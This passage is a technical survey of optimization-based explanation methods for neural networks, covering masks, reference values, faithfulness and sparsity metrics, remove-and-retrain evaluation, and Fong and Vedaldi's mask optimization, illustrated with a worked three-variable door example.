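# Optimization-Based Explanations of Neural Network Predictions: Faithfulness and Scaling to High-Dimensional Inputs

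## What it means to explain a prediction by optimization

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training sets those weights so that the function turns an input (a photograph, a loan application, a sentence) into a useful output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a robin. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but can rarely work out from them why the network labelled a particular photograph "robin". Much research therefore tries to explain single predictions after training, usually by identifying the parts of the input that mattered. Sometimes the law requires an explanation. A United States lender that rejects an applicant must state its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that those reasons must accurately reflect what the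 scoring model did.

One way to produce such explanations is to define a numerical score for candidate explanations and have an algorithm search for the candidate that scores best. The algorithm may look for the smallest part of the input that preserves the output, a simple function that imitates the network near this input, or a changed input that produces a different output. This approach is appealing because the score defines what the explanation means. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) argued in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that most earlier methods for highlighting image regions produced intuitive pictures with no clear meaning, and they proposed an explicit objective instead.

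### Inputs, masks and reference values

The model $f$ is the trained network with its weights fixed. Its input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. If the network scores many classes, $f(x)$ is the score of the class being explained. The input dimension $d$ is the number of variables that an explanation can score or select. An image from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. For a language model, the variables are usually tokens, which are words and word fragments.

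Whoever builds the explanation can partly choose $d$. Fong and Vedaldi optimize a 28 by 28 grid of values and enlarge it eightfold in each dimension to cover a 224 by 224 image, so they search over 784 numbers even though the network takes in 150,528.

An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each variable, giving how much that variable contributed to the prediction. A mask is also a list of $d$ numbers, but each lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the variable to keep. A network built for 784 numbers needs 784 numbers, so nobody can simply leave a pixel out. Something has to take its place, and that something is the reference value $r_i$. Masking replaces each $x_i$ by

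$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\, r_i .$$

Common references for images include black, an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image, and the choice can change the answer completely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a two-variable example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along the straight line from the reference to the input, gives each variable a credit of one half when the reference is $(0,0)$, but credits of 0 and 1 when the reference is $(1,0)$. Both answers are correct, since they compare the same prediction with different references.

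The reference also determines whether a subset of variables is "enough" to preserve the prediction. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes filling the removed variables with fixed values from filling them with the most damaging values an adversarial search can find near the input. A handful of pixels that preserve the prediction against a black background may fail to do so against the worst background.

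A function of three variables is small enough to work through by hand, and later sections will return to this one:

$$f = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3), \qquad x = (1,1,1), \qquad r = (0,0,0).$$

Suppose a door opens when given a valid badge and at least one of two keys. All three are present, so the door opens. Removing one of these variables means setting it to 0.

| Variables removed | Output |
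|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 |
| $x_1$, alone or with others | 0 |

### The common objective

Most of the methods in this report solve some version of one problem. Over all candidate explanations $E$ of a permitted kind, find

$$\min_E \; L(E; f, x) + \lambda\, C(E).$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly $E$ accounts for the model's behaviour, $C$ measures how complicated $E$ is, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much complexity counts against $E$. Fong and Vedaldi get this form by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how $f$ responds to certain inputs. The rule's faithfulness is then its prediction accuracy, and finding a good explanation becomes an ordinary learning problem. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives nearly the same formula for LIME, a method that fits a simple function around one input.

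Without the complexity term, the problem has useless solutions. The complete input determines the model's output, so it always counts as a faithful explanation, as *BAGEL* (2022) points out in its benchmark for graph neural networks. If the explanation is a function rather than a set of variables, $f$ itself is perfectly faithful.

In the door example, let an explanation be a set of variables to keep, let $L$ be the drop in output when the others are set to 0, and let $C$ be the number of variables kept. The objective $L + \lambda C$ is 1 if we keep nothing and $1 + \lambda$ if we keep only $x_1$, since the door stays shut. It is $2\lambda$ if we keep $x_1$ and either $x_2$ or $x_3$, and $3\lambda$ if we keep all three. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and one half, both pairs minimize the objective. Above one half, the empty set minimizes it, so the explanation contains no variables. Even in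 this small example, the explanation depends on $\lambda$ and need not be unique. A program that returns only $\{x_1, x_2\}$ leaves its user unaware that $x_3$ could replace $x_2$.

Some researchers avoid choosing $\lambda$ by fixing the complexity in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words or image patches at $K$. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area and looks for the mask of that size that maximizes the model's output.

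The methods differ most in what the optimizer varies. Some vary a mask or a subset of variables. Masks with values between 0 and 1 suit gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains networks. Choosing exactly $k$ regions is a combinatorial problem because the value of one region can depend on which others are present, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes. Other methods vary the coefficients of a surrogate, a simple and usually linear function fitted to the model's outputs on altered copies of $x$, and use those coefficients as the attribution. Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, also fit this description. Still other methods vary the input itself. The loss is then the distance between the model's output and a different, chosen output, and the complexity is the size of the change to $x$. In the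 door example, the smallest change that works is removing the badge.

### Reading off the gradient instead

Using the gradient of $f$ at $x$ as the attribution takes much less computation than searching for one. For each variable, the gradient gives the slope of the output under a tiny change to that variable alone, and one backward pass through the network computes all $d$ slopes.

The door rule has a smooth form that agrees with it on all eight combinations of 0 and 1:

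$$f(x) = x_1 (x_2 + x_3 - x_2 x_3).$$

Its three partial derivatives are $x_2 + x_3 - x_2 x_3$, $x_1(1 - x_3)$ and $x_1(1 - x_2)$, which equal $(1, 0, 0)$ at $(1,1,1)$. The gradient therefore gives the two keys no importance, although removing both shuts the door. If we write the function as $x_1\,(1 - (1-x_2)(1-x_3))$, we can see that the keys affect the output only through the product $(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$, whose slope is zero at $(1,1,1)$. Reducing both keys from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output by only 0.01, but reducing both to 0 lowers it by 1.

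Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same failure in a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and deleting either input alone has no effect, so their influence shows only when both are deleted together. The gradient can fail even with one variable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, though the output differs from the output at the reference $x = 0$ and $x$ is the only possible cause. Fong and Vedaldi object that the gradient of a purely linear classifier is the same for every image, so it cannot indicate what mattered in a particular one.

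Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend the gradient for smooth models on continuous data. They require scores to be proportional to the change in output when a variable moves a little. They prove that any method meeting this requirement either is equivalent to the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the model. They attribute the gradient's poor reputation to discrete data such as words and pixels, where researchers take large steps. They add that a zero slope is less misleading than it looks, because a smooth model also has small slopes nearby. This is true in the door example, where each key's slope is still only 0.1 when both keys are at 0.9.

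Their argument seems right for the question they pose. A doctor, for example, may want to know what the model would predict if a patient's blood pressure rose slightly. Someone who asks which part of a photograph is needed for the prediction wants to know what happens when parts are deleted, which is a large change to the input. Optimization can answer this second question because it evaluates $f$ far from $x$. Fong and Vedaldi's search still uses gradients, but it computes about 300 of them at successive masks, so it can leave a flat region where a single gradient would give little information.

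### Faithful to the output, faithful to the mechanism, convincing to a reader

Output faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts the model's output when someone changes parts of the input. Testing it requires only the ability to run $f$. The objective above minimizes some version of unfaithfulness, but different versions can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard measures can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they trace the conflict to what the explanation leaves unspecified. Take the set $\{x_1\}$, the badge, in the door example. Removing the badge shuts the door, so the prediction depends on the badge, but keeping only the badge also leaves the door shut, so the badge is not sufficient. Whether $\{x_1\}$ is a good explanation therefore depends on whether a reader takes it to mean that the prediction depends on the badge or that the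 badge is sufficient. Deletion curves test dependence by tracking the output as variables are removed from the full input, and insertion curves test sufficiency by tracking it as variables are added to a blank one.

The choice of altered inputs matters as much. Potyka and colleagues imagine a credit model that has learnt to give low scores to an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A surrogate that uses only income can match the model's outputs closely, and a reader would conclude that the model ignores ethnicity. Changing ethnicity while keeping income fixed would expose the error. Sampling only realistic applicants makes such a test less likely, and Potyka and colleagues warn that it amplifies the problem.

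Internal faithfulness is a stricter standard that requires an explanation to reflect the computation that produced the prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it layer by layer: the intermediate values that the explanation implies must closely match the network's own. An explanation that matches only the final output has what the paper calls behavioural faithfulness. Two networks can produce identical outputs through different computations. One might compute "$x_2$ OR $x_3$" and then combine the result with $x_1$ using AND. Another might compute "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" and "$x_1$ AND $x_3$" separately and join them with an OR. Their outputs agree on all eight possible inputs, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

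Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output should not depend on wiring details, so their axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Attributions that satisfy this axiom therefore cannot show how a network is wired. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge this limit, saying that their method mainly addresses what the network has learned to do, not how it does it. Surrogates can be partially checked by applying one attribution method to both the model and its surrogate and counting how many top-ranked variables they share. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this check as internal faithfulness. It is weaker evidence than a match of intermediate values, because it compares two further explanations without examining the internals of either function.

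Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations that humans wrote. Its output may persuade readers even if it has no connection to the classifier it describes. Similarly, a heat map that closely matches the bird in an image is plausible, but if the network recognizes birds by the branches they sit on, a faithful heat map should highlight the branches.

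### Three senses of scale

Researchers who say an explanation method "scales" may mean that it handles more input variables, handles a larger network, or finishes sooner. The number of variables determines how many candidate explanations exist. The door has $2^3 = 8$ subsets of variables, while an MNIST digit has $2^{784}$, about $10^{236}$. Network size determines how much computation each evaluation of $f$ takes and, for methods that prove their explanations correct, how hard the proof is. Computing time depends on both, and on how many evaluations the method makes. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining a prediction from 5,000 altered inputs took under 3 seconds for a collection of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining a prediction of Inception, a Google image network, took about 10 minutes.

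Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, varied input size and network depth separately to compare their proof-based tool with an earlier one called VeriX. They first resized MNIST images from 10 × 10 up to 50 × 50 pixels, keeping the network's hidden layers unchanged. VeriX's running time climbed steeply because it calls a verifier once for every pixel, while their tool makes a single call and its time stayed fairly stable. When they deepened the network from one hidden layer to four, VeriX slowed moderately and their tool slowed more. The two tools produce different kinds of explanation, so only the growth rates are comparable, and a claim that either tool "scales better" needs to specify whether it refers to input size or network depth.

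In *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), the running time for computing exact Shapley values is at most the number of branches the search explores multiplied by the time it takes to push bounds through the network once. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of variables, while a larger network makes each branch take longer.

Network size remains the tighter limit for proofs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) still needs on the order of an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and those networks were specially trained to make verification easier. Methods that only run the model can handle much larger networks. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* covers LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model of about seven billion parameters that answers questions about images, but it chooses among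 image regions, so $d$ is far below the number of pixels.

Computing time can also fall without any change in $d$ or in the network. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) builds on methods that train a second network to output a mask directly, which removes the search for each new input but adds computation during training. This speedup does not by itself make the explanations more faithful. Faithfulness can also vary with the network when $d$ is fixed. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) found that on very deep or highly robust networks, altering the selected part of the input changed the output less, which lowered the explanation's measured faithfulness.

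## How faithfulness and sparsity are measured

Nearly every test of output faithfulness involves replacing some variables and running the model again. The tests differ in which variables they replace, what they replace them with, and whether they check only the order of the scores or also their size.

### Insertion and deletion curves

An attribution ranks the variables, and the best-known tests use only this ranking. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed them along with a method of the same name, which scores pixels using the model's outputs on many randomly masked copies of an image. A deletion curve tracks the model's output as the tester replaces the variables with their reference values step by step, most important first. An insertion curve tracks the output as the tester restores the variables in the same order. The area under each curve, with the horizontal axis scaled from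 0 to 1, gives a single score. A good attribution has a small deletion area, because the output collapses early, and a large insertion area, because the output recovers early.

In the door example, the door opens with the badge $x_1$ and at least one of the keys $x_2$ and $x_3$. Three rankings give these results, with straight lines joining the points:

| Ranking | Insertion | Area | Deletion | Area |
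|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |

Swapping the badge and a key in the first two positions doesn't change the insertion curve, because the door needs both to open. The swap does change the deletion curve, because the badge is the only item whose removal alone shuts the door. But the orders (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) have the same deletion area and different insertion areas, so neither curve can replace the other.

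The deletion and insertion curves also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that the early steps of deletion stay close to the actual image, while insertion starts from a black image far from it. In its tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE leads on insertion and its own method on deletion.

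Areas from different datasets are not comparable. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the insertion area for LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, falls from 0.807 on the small digits of MNIST to 0.34 on ImageNet photographs, so LIME appears to do worse on ImageNet. Its deletion area falls from 0.388 to 0.051, so by that measure it appears to do much better. The survey attributes the lower insertion area to image size, because a larger image needs more pixels before the model recognizes it. The networks and the number of classes also differ between these datasets, so image size is probably not the only cause. An area means little without a comparison to the area for a random ranking of the same variables, on the same model and images.

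### Infidelity

Rankings ignore the size of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a measure that uses it. Let $I$ be a random list of $d$ numbers to subtract from the input, and let $\Phi$ be the attribution. The infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I \cdot \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\right].$$

The product $I \cdot \Phi$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

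For the door, let $I$ be a list of zeros and ones that marks the variables to remove, with all eight subsets equally likely. The attribution $(1, 0, 0)$ predicts that the door shuts exactly when the badge is missing. This is correct for seven of the eight subsets. When both keys are missing and the badge is present, it predicts no drop, but the actual drop is 1. The infidelity is therefore 1/8.

The distribution of $I$ is a free choice, and Yeh and colleagues list several options: moving the input all the way to one reference, moving it to a noisy reference, or removing random subsets of it. For images they prefer to remove square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain. The choice affects which explanation methods score best, since different distributions of $I$ make different familiar methods optimal, among them the gradient and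 Shapley values.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead. They remove random subsets of a fixed size and correlate each subset's summed scores with the drop in output. This measure does not penalize errors of scale. For the door with subsets of size one, $(1,0,0)$ and $(100,0,0)$ both correlate perfectly with the drops, although the second attribution has a very large infidelity. With subsets of size two, the correlation is undefined because every removal shuts the door and the drops do not vary.

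### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

Explanations of text classifiers often take the form of a rationale, a set $R$ of words or sentences that supports the label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, score a rationale with two differences:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R).$$

Here $x \setminus R$ is the text without the rationale, and $f(R)$ is the output on the rationale alone. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The sufficiency score is easy to misread, because a high score means that the rationale is not enough. In the door example, the badge alone scores 1 on both, so it is comprehensive but insufficient. The badge and one key together score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, the best possible values.

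Attributions give every token a score, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many tokens as human annotators marked on average, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Percentages do not make long and short texts fully comparable. Documents average 4,761 tokens in one dataset and 16 in another, so the top 1 per cent is about 48 tokens in the first and less than one in the second.

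They also scored random rankings as a baseline. On movie reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. On short sentence pairs, attention weights (the numbers a network uses to mix information between tokens) had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 of a random ranking. The reports of medical trials give an example of plausibility without faithfulness. Attention agreed with the evidence that humans had marked far better than the gradient did, at 0.506 against 0.016 on a scale up to 1. But removing the tokens that attention ranked highest did not lower the model's output, while removing those the gradient ranked highest lowered it by 0.046. The model performed poorly on that dataset, so the size of these differences deserves little weight.

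### Five measures of sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of variables with a non-zero score, or the size of the set if the explanation is a set. For an attribution $a$, the sum of absolute scores, $\sum_i |a_i|$, is a common substitute. It suits optimization because it changes smoothly almost everywhere, and penalizing it tends to push many scores to exactly zero.

Bhatt and colleagues measure how concentrated the scores are. They divide each absolute score by the total, $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$, and take the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The entropy is 0 when one variable has all the importance and $\ln d$ when all $d$ variables share it equally.

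The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, also measures concentration. If $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(d)}$ are the same shares in increasing order, then

$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\, \frac{d - k + \tfrac12}{d}.$$

The Gini index is 0 when all scores are equal and $1 - 1/d$ when only one of the $d$ variables has a nonzero score, so a higher value means a sparser explanation. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies it to attributions. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested fifteen measures against six desirable properties, and only the Gini index had all six. One property, "Robin Hood", is restated in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) as the requirement that taking from a large entry to give to a small one must lower sparsity. Another, "Rising Tide", requires that adding the same amount to every entry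 also lower sparsity, unless the entries were all equal.

For images, some researchers focus more on how grainy a map looks than on how many pixels it uses. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) break the map into waves of different spatial frequencies and take the average frequency, weighted by the power in each wave. Grainier maps have a higher average.

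These measures can disagree even on a row of four pixels. The last column gives the average frequency in cycles per pixel.

| Attribution | Non-zero scores | Sum | Entropy | Gini | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

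The attribution in the top row is the sparsest in the table by entropy and the Gini index, but it ties for the most non-zero scores and has the largest sum. The bottom row has the smallest sum and the lowest frequency, even though it spreads its importance as thinly as possible. Only frequency separates the two middle rows, since the other measures don't depend on where the pixels are.

Entropy and the Gini index also respond differently to larger inputs. Adding 100 pixels with a score of zero to the second row leaves its entropy at 0.69 but raises its Gini index from 0.50 to 0.98. A high Gini index on a large image may therefore mainly reflect a large background.

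### Why sparsity and faithfulness belong together

Either goal is trivial to reach alone, so a report that gives only one of the two numbers leaves out what the method paid for it. The door shows the exchange in miniature. For each permitted number of non-zero scores, this is the lowest infidelity that any attribution can reach, with all eight removals equally likely:

| Non-zero scores | A best attribution | Infidelity |
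|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.625 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.125 |
| 2 | (5/6, 1/3, 0) | 0.083 |
| 3 | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.063 |

Scoring the badge provides most of the faithfulness, and scoring each key adds a little. Some error remains even with all three scores, because losing a key matters only if the other key is missing too, and a single fixed score for each key can't capture that dependence.

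On real data, a sparsity penalty can also mislead when variables are correlated. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, fit sparse linear explanations to a model that predicts the fuel efficiency of cars. A car's weight and engine displacement rise together, and the penalty tends to give the more important variable a larger coefficient and the other a smaller one. A reader could take the small coefficient to mean that the model ignores that variable. For images, they add a different penalty that spreads the weight across neighbouring pixels, and accept a less sparse result.

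A map can be sparse because it wrongly leaves out important features. *GANMEX* (2020) found that Integrated Gradients with a reference value of zero produced maps about as sparse as those of the best methods it compared. The paper suggests that this was partly because the zero reference wrongly hid some key features. The Gini index alone would not reveal this error, because it measures only sparsity.

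Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this trade-off for gradients. Raw gradient maps of photographs look grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM does so by building a coarse map from a layer inside the network. In effect, each method explains a smoother function than $f$. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the gradients of $f$ and those of the smoother function, summed over the data. The smoother function usually can't be written down, so they use the change in average spatial frequency as a proxy for the gap.

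Mehrpanah and colleagues averaged their measurements over 1,000 images for a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The raw gradient had a frequency of 0.390 in the paper's scaled units and a gap of zero by definition. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency to 0.286, which gave a gap of 0.104. They then trained the same architecture with a smoother activation function, the simple non-linear step that each unit applies. The raw gradient's frequency fell to 0.202, and its gap was still zero.

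The trade-off between frequency and gap is partly arithmetic here, because a method that lowers the frequency by some amount creates a gap of exactly that amount. A map with the right graininess in the wrong places would have no gap. The result with the smoother activation is more informative, since it shows that much of the speckle came from the network and not from the explanation method. But using a smoother activation requires training a different network, which does not help someone who has to explain one already in use.

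### How the reference value changes the result

The reference value affects faithfulness scores as well as attributions. Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for their insertion and deletion curves. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because a classifier may classify an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas as a balloon. The blurred start gave every method a higher score. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

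Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the fill matters in a medical setting. They used 1,022 MRI scans, each of one breast, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer, a network that splits images into patches and passes information between them, on 792 of the scans and kept 116 for testing. They ranked the patches with several explanation methods and removed them in steps of 5 per cent, using four methods of removal. Black and white fills set a patch to ten standard deviations below and above the mean intensity, respectively, values outside the range of the test scans. A third fill used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth method, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged but stopped information from the patch reaching the rest of the transformer's computation.

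These are some of the deletion areas, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients across the layers. With black patches, all the methods score about as well as a random ranking, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps beat random by almost 0.1, and Grad-CAM's maps beat it by 0.176. The leading method also changes with the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout leads with black, Grad-CAM leads with white and with the lowest intensity, and the two tie under attention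 masking. Their confidence intervals overlap under every fill, so the change of leader is weak evidence on its own. The evidence that black patches nearly eliminate the methods' advantage over random is much stronger.

Poolpol and colleagues think the black and white fills fail because they create strong artefacts, and they recommend attention masking. Their study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. Attention masking also requires a transformer, and incomplete images may also be out of distribution for a network trained only on complete ones.

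### Off-distribution inputs and retraining

An off-distribution input is one unlike the training data, such as a half-blackened photograph. Björklund and colleagues show the difficulty with a two-variable dataset whose points all lie in two narrow bands, at $x_2 \approx -1$ and $x_2 \approx +1$. Two models can agree on every real data point and still behave quite differently in the empty space between the bands. An explanation based on samples from this space may assign importance to $x_2$ near a given point for one model but not for the other. Both explanations would be accurate, but their usefulness depends on whether the models will ever receive inputs from that space.

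*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on clean photographs fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network, trained on photographs with the same damage, reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged images still held most of the information, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on images like them.

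Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution. Three common methods, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than random rankings on any of three datasets. Two other methods, one using the squares of many noisy gradients and the other using their variance, did far better.

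ROAR takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on every modified dataset. It also tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose that two variables always carry the same information and $f$ uses only one of them. A correct attribution marks that one, the tester removes it, and the new network learns to use the other. Accuracy does not fall, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove pixels at several levels so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal the redundancy.

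Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another way information about the class can leak. If removed pixels all have one colour, the new network can detect where they were, and the shape of the removed area may reveal the class. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on the masks alone, with no image content. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent on the full images.

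ROAD ("remove and debias") therefore fills the holes less visibly. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, with direct neighbours counting twice as much as diagonal ones. With a fixed fill, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first produced rankings of eight attribution methods with a rank correlation of about 0. With the new fill, the correlation rose to about 0.6. Retraining then changed the rankings so little that ROAD omits it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

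A better fill does not remove every bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. This alone does not prove the tests wrong, because smoothing a noisy measurement can make it a better estimate. However, the paper also compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph. A retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle. Neither choice involves the model, so ROAR evidently gives better scores to compact shapes regardless of what they show about the model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of each map's blurriness alongside its score.

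### What realistic infilling assumes

Gaps can also be filled with content that the model cannot distinguish from real image content. Rong and colleagues mention networks that generate images as a more sophisticated option than averaging neighbours, and Bhatt and colleagues note that such a network can also learn the reference value. However, the test then depends on a second model. Even ROAD's simple fill assumes that a pixel resembles its neighbours, which is true in a patch of sky but not at the edge of a wing, and a generator assumes much more. If it has learned that a bird's body comes with a bird's head, it may regenerate a head that was removed, and the output will hardly change however much $f$ relies on heads.

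In the door example, suppose that everyone on record with a badge also carries both keys. If both keys are removed from the input and the gap is filled realistically, given the badge, the fill puts both keys back. The door stays open, and the keys appear not to matter. Filling the gap with zeros shuts the door, though no such visitor is on record. Both fills test the same function, but the realistic fill tests it on the visitors who actually come, and the zero fill on a visitor who has no keys. Someone checking a lock for faults would want the zero fill, and the biased credit model that Potyka and colleagues imagine needs the same kind of unrealistic test.

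Björklund and colleagues fit their explanation to the model's outputs on existing data, keeping only the subset of items that a linear function matches well. Because they don't invent inputs, they need no fill or generator, but they do need enough real examples that are aligned with the input. This works for handwritten digits, which are all centred and scaled alike. They write that more complex images would need more data.

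## Optimizing a mask over the input

Finding a good mask means searching over $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. Fong and Vedaldi did this with gradient descent in 2017, and most later mask methods change one part of their procedure. Below, $f(m)$ is short for the model's output on the masked input.

### Fong and Vedaldi's method

Fong and Vedaldi give two versions of the problem. The deletion version looks for the smallest part of the input whose removal lowers the output:

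$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f(m).$$

The preservation version looks for the smallest part that keeps the output high by itself:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i m_i - f(m).$$

In the door example, the door opens only with the badge $x_1$ and at least one of the keys $x_2$ and $x_3$. The deletion and preservation versions give different answers. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best deletion mask removes only the badge, for an objective value of 0.2. Removing both keys gives 0.4, and removing nothing gives 1. The best preservation masks keep the badge and one key, which gives $-1 + 0.4 = -0.6$.

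*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion tends to give smaller explanations than preservation on photographs, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than preserving enough of it. Preservation can work better on other data. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) compared the two on sequences simulated with a hidden Markov model. Deletion raised recall, which measures how many of the important inputs a method finds, from 0.781 to 0.863, but did worse on every other measure. The deletion objective was also harder to define because a prediction can move away from its original value in many directions, so the paper pushed it towards the prediction for an all-zero input.

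Fong and Vedaldi use a blurred copy of a photograph as the reference when explaining it by deletion. Their initial mask blurs the smallest central circle that lowers the score by 99 per cent as much as blurring the whole image would. The optimizer then repeatedly applies the mask, runs the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each mask value, and adjusts every value slightly to reduce the loss.

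With only these two terms in the loss, the search often finds a mask that lowers the network's output without hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole. Small, carefully built patterns can make a neural network misclassify an input, and an optimizer that only has to lower the output will find them.

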